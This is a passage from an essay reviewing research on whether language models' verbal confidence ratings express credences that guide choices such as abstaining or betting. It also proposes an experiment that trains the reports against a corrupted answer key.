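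Some confidence reports seem to depend more on familiarity with the subject than on knowledge of the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with how famous the subject of a question was and with whether the model had known the answer beforehand. For GPT-4o, confidence had a correlation of 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39. Among questions on obscure subjects, fame had no relation to confidence, but knowledge still explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings. That 2% could reflect a credence in the answer or only a signal that recall had succeeded.

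Comparing a model with an outsider therefore cannot settle whether the model's reports express credences. Researchers would learn more from questions on which the outsider's estimate differs from the credence that the model's choices suggest. For example, the outsider might give an answer an 80% chance of being right, while the model will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right. If the model reported 50%, that would suggest its report follows whatever drives the bet, whereas 80% would suggest it follows the model's record on such questions.

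## Does the reported confidence also guide what the model does?

On most accounts, both mentalist and behaviourist, a credence shows in what people do as well as in what they say. If a man says that a bridge has a 70% chance of holding, then drives his family across it to save five minutes, either he doesn't believe the 70% or he has very unusual priorities. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise include use among their conditions for a belief-like representation. So a number that affects only a model's confidence report is a weak candidate for its credence, however well the report scores.

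The easiest choice to study in a question-answering model is whether it answers or abstains. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

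At first, the models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it to fit the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on the ten-phrase scale from the Gemma experiments described earlier. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining, so neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

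The researchers then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The other models abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions.

GPT-4o's earlier answer probability helped predict when it would abstain. A rise of 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was 77%, compared with only 38% for Gemma. But the prediction was loose, as a regression on GPT-4o's answer probability alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

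Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether a question's difficulty explained abstention better. They measured difficulty as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 attempts with the options shuffled. Once they had accounted for answer probability, this rate added almost nothing to the explanation of GPT-4o's abstentions, though it still mattered for Gemma. GPT-4o's choices therefore seemed to follow something about its current answer more than how often it got the question right.

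To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 questions. They built the steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the option to abstain. On 25 of these, its best option was much more probable than abstaining (0.64 against 0.12 on average), and on the other 25 the two were almost equally probable (0.29 against 0.27). Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence.

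They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate step. A shift in probability between the real options and abstaining accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given answer probability for another 26.2%.

Finally, the researchers told the models to judge their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a stated threshold. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, which gave 11,000 decisions for GPT-4o. The threshold and GPT-4o's original answer probability had about equal effects on whether it abstained. But none of the models followed the rule exactly. A model with 80% confidence should start abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. At an answer probability of 80%, GPT-4o started abstaining at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at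 76%.

Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can use a threshold when the instructions are worded favourably, but not that it normally would.

### Stated confidence predicts choices better than it predicts correctness

The models' written ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their answer probabilities did. The table also gives the ECE of the ratings before and after a correction:

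| Model | AUROC: answer probability | AUROC: rating | ECE: rating | ECE: corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.005 |

Yet adding the ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer probability, difficulty and the content of the question. When the models were free to abstain, the ratings raised the fit from 0.14 to 0.21 for Gemma and from 0.15 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. So the ratings and the choices have something in common that answer probability does not capture.

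The correction replaces each phrase's probability with one fitted to the model's accuracy on other questions, without reversing the order of the phrases. The corrected ratings still helped predict abstention. A rating can therefore rise and fall with whatever guides a model's choices even when its face value is badly wrong.

The corrected numbers may differ from the model's credences despite their low ECE, because the correction fits the ratings to outcomes. Recalibration did the same in the worked example, when it replaced a credence of 95% with a report of 85%. A low ECE is also easy to reach when ratings barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

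In his later study of eight models, Kumaran took the four that don't reason before answering and removed the part of their ratings that answer probability could account for. What remained still predicted whether a model would later abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (median 0.49).

This is a reason to doubt that the link between ratings and choices would survive confidence training. A proper scoring rule penalises a report for varying with anything that carries no information about correctness. Training would therefore tend to remove the part of the ratings that predicted choices better than answer probability could. The trained report might still be linked to the choices through information about correctness that both depend on.

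### What the steering changed

The steering vector may represent a tendency to abstain rather than low confidence, since the researchers built it from questions on which the model either nearly abstained or came nowhere near abstaining. A person can decline to answer out of caution, without having a low credence in their answer.

The mediation analysis doesn't settle whether the reported confidence guides what the model does. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real answer. The intermediate step that accounted for 67.1% of the effect was the change in the gap between these probabilities, which is almost the same thing as the decision whether to abstain.

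Kumaran partly answered the objection with an experiment on Gemma 4 31B. He compared the model's activations just after the 100 answers it gave the highest confidence ratings with those just after the 100 it gave the lowest. No prompt had mentioned abstaining by that point. He then removed from the resulting vector the component it shared with a similar vector for answer probability. Steering the model towards low confidence with the remaining vector made it abstain more often when it later had the choice. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only 15% of questions without steering.

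So a direction that Kumaran derived from the ratings alone can influence a choice. He claims only that the written rating and the choice reflect a common internal state, not that the rating causes the choice. As before, that state could be a credence or only a readiness to stand by the answer.

### Models that ignore the stakes

In other experiments, models often failed to act on the confidence they stated. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or abstain, with penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for wrong answers. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

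On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points or more. At 10 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 91%. GPT-5-nano's choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time, and its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.69. When Wang and colleagues made the choice for the model by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold, the score rose to −0.004, slightly below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

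These results fit poorly with the credence view, but a model could believe its 51% and still not care about losing points, or it could be bad at applying the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the second possibility on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to compare it with a threshold. On a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. If models can't use a probability even when they are given one, their failure to act on their own reports is little evidence of whether those reports express credences.

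Moon also found that adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A model's abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that it is using its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues have better evidence, because they predicted which questions a model would abstain on.

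### Choices other than abstaining

A model might have learned when to write "I don't know" without using its confidence for any other choice. Smolin and Wilder tested a wider range of choices. Their models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social-science experiment would turn out.

The models faced the same decision in three framings. The first was an instruction to act if the probability was above a third. The second made missing a true case twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score should make the same choice in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra nearly did, while weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from two of the framings also predicted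 choices in the remaining one.

This is good evidence that capable models act as if they have degrees of belief, and that their stated probabilities carry information about those beliefs. But Smolin and Wilder asked about the world, not about the models' own answers, and a report can agree with sensible choices without guiding them. If a doctor and a statistician both understand the relevant medicine, the doctor's prescriptions will fit the statistician's estimates even if the doctor has never seen them.

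*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests for whether reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind a model's choices, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. The first is that the model's choice shouldn't help predict the true outcome once we know the report. If it does, the model used information that it left out of its report. The second is that choices should shift steadily as the reported probability rises. If a model passes both tests, some roughly rational agent who held the reported beliefs could have made the same choices.

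One study tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model setup and task, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the reported probabilities lacked, even after recalibration. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Decisions shifted steadily with the reported probabilities in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

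A report trained to the best possible score could pass the first test without guiding what the model does. If the report uses all the information behind the model's choices, knowing those choices would not help predict the outcome any better. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing their tests does not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. To find out whether a trained report and the model's choices have a common source, researchers need to change one and check whether the other changes too.

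### Rewarding reports and rewarding choices

Kumaran, Wang, Smolin and Wilder, and Yamin studied existing models and did not train them with a proper scoring rule. Much recent training work rewards the choice itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model with an 85% threshold gains 0.15 for a right answer, loses 0.85 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trains models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target. If a model learned to abstain well this way, that would not show that training a report changes choices that were not rewarded.

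Training on the Brier score can change a model's choices for a different reason. Tan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a modified version of HotpotQA. The model abstained on 94% of questions when the reward was the Brier score alone, but on 29% with another reward based on that score. The Brier score alone gives no bonus for correctness, so training directly favoured abstaining, and the model didn't have to use its confidence to decide.

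Other researchers use the model's reported confidence to make the decision for it. *BAS* (2026) scores these reports by how well someone would do if they used the model's answer whenever its reported confidence reached their threshold. The reports can score very well even if they have no effect on the model's own choices.

### A proposed test

In a proposed experiment, researchers would train a model's confidence reports on several topics with a proper scoring rule and an accurate answer key, keeping its answers fixed. In separate conversations that they never reward, they would ask it to make choices whose payoffs depend on the facts. For example, it could name the most it would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, or decide whether to look the film up for a small fee. It could also choose which of two answers to stake a point on, which is similar to the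 comparisons between questions in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025).

They would then continue the confidence training, but change the answer key so that it rejects a random 30% of right answers about films. If the best-scoring report for "David Fincher" was 90%, it falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The model sees no new evidence about who directed the film, and the ticket still pays according to who actually directed it. A second copy of the model would get the same amount of extra training with accurate marks, to show what further training does by itself. If the reports fall to 63% and the model will still pay 90 cents for the ticket, its reports track how often the key accepts its answers, not the state that guides its choices.

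Next, the researchers would keep the training the same and change the evidence, for example by adding a passage to the prompt in which a reliable source names a different director. This also tests whether the model's choices can change. If the ticket price doesn't respond to the passage either, its failure to follow the marks is uninformative, because the model may be bad at pricing tickets, as Moon's models were bad at using thresholds.

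| View | Change the marks | Change the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The report expresses credence | Report and choices move together, or neither moves | Both move together |
| The report only estimates correctness | Report moves, choices stay | Choices move; report moves if the evidence helps predict the marks |
| There is no sharp line | Report moves, and some choices follow part of the way | Both move, by amounts that vary between choices |

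Changing the evidence alone cannot separate the views, because a good estimate of correctness should also fall when a reliable source contradicts the answer. It would be telling if the model's reports responded to both changes while its choices responded only to the evidence. The report might then still depend on the model's credence, but through a conversion that training had adjusted to fit the marks. We should expect this result if Guo and colleagues are right that confidence training mostly changes how a model reads out its existing states.

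A defender of the credence view could reply that the 63% expresses a credence about the marking and the 90 cents expresses one about the film. Researchers could check this by asking the model about the grader and the film separately. Answers of 63% about the grader and 90% about the film would support the reply, but the defender would then have to give up the claim that the trained report states the model's credence in its answer.

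If the ticket price fell to 63 cents along with the report, that would count against the view that the report only estimates correctness. Someone who holds that view could reply that training on false marks had also affected the choices, because the reports and choices use some of the same parameters. A defender of the credence view would say that the training had changed the model's belief, much as a person might start to doubt her knowledge of films after seeing many of her answers marked wrong. Testing more kinds of choice would help. If the model also became more willing to pay to look the film up, and less willing to rely on Fincher having directed it when answering other questions, the estimate would be functioning as a belief, whatever had produced it.

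Someone who sees no sharp line between a model's credence and the information it uses could accommodate almost any mixture of results, so their view is hard to test unless they commit to a prediction beforehand. They could predict, for instance, that ticket prices will follow the reported confidence more closely than decisions to look things up will. Their view would fare worst if every choice followed the report exactly, or if none changed at all. They could call either result one of the clear cases their view allows, but the simpler views would have predicted it better.
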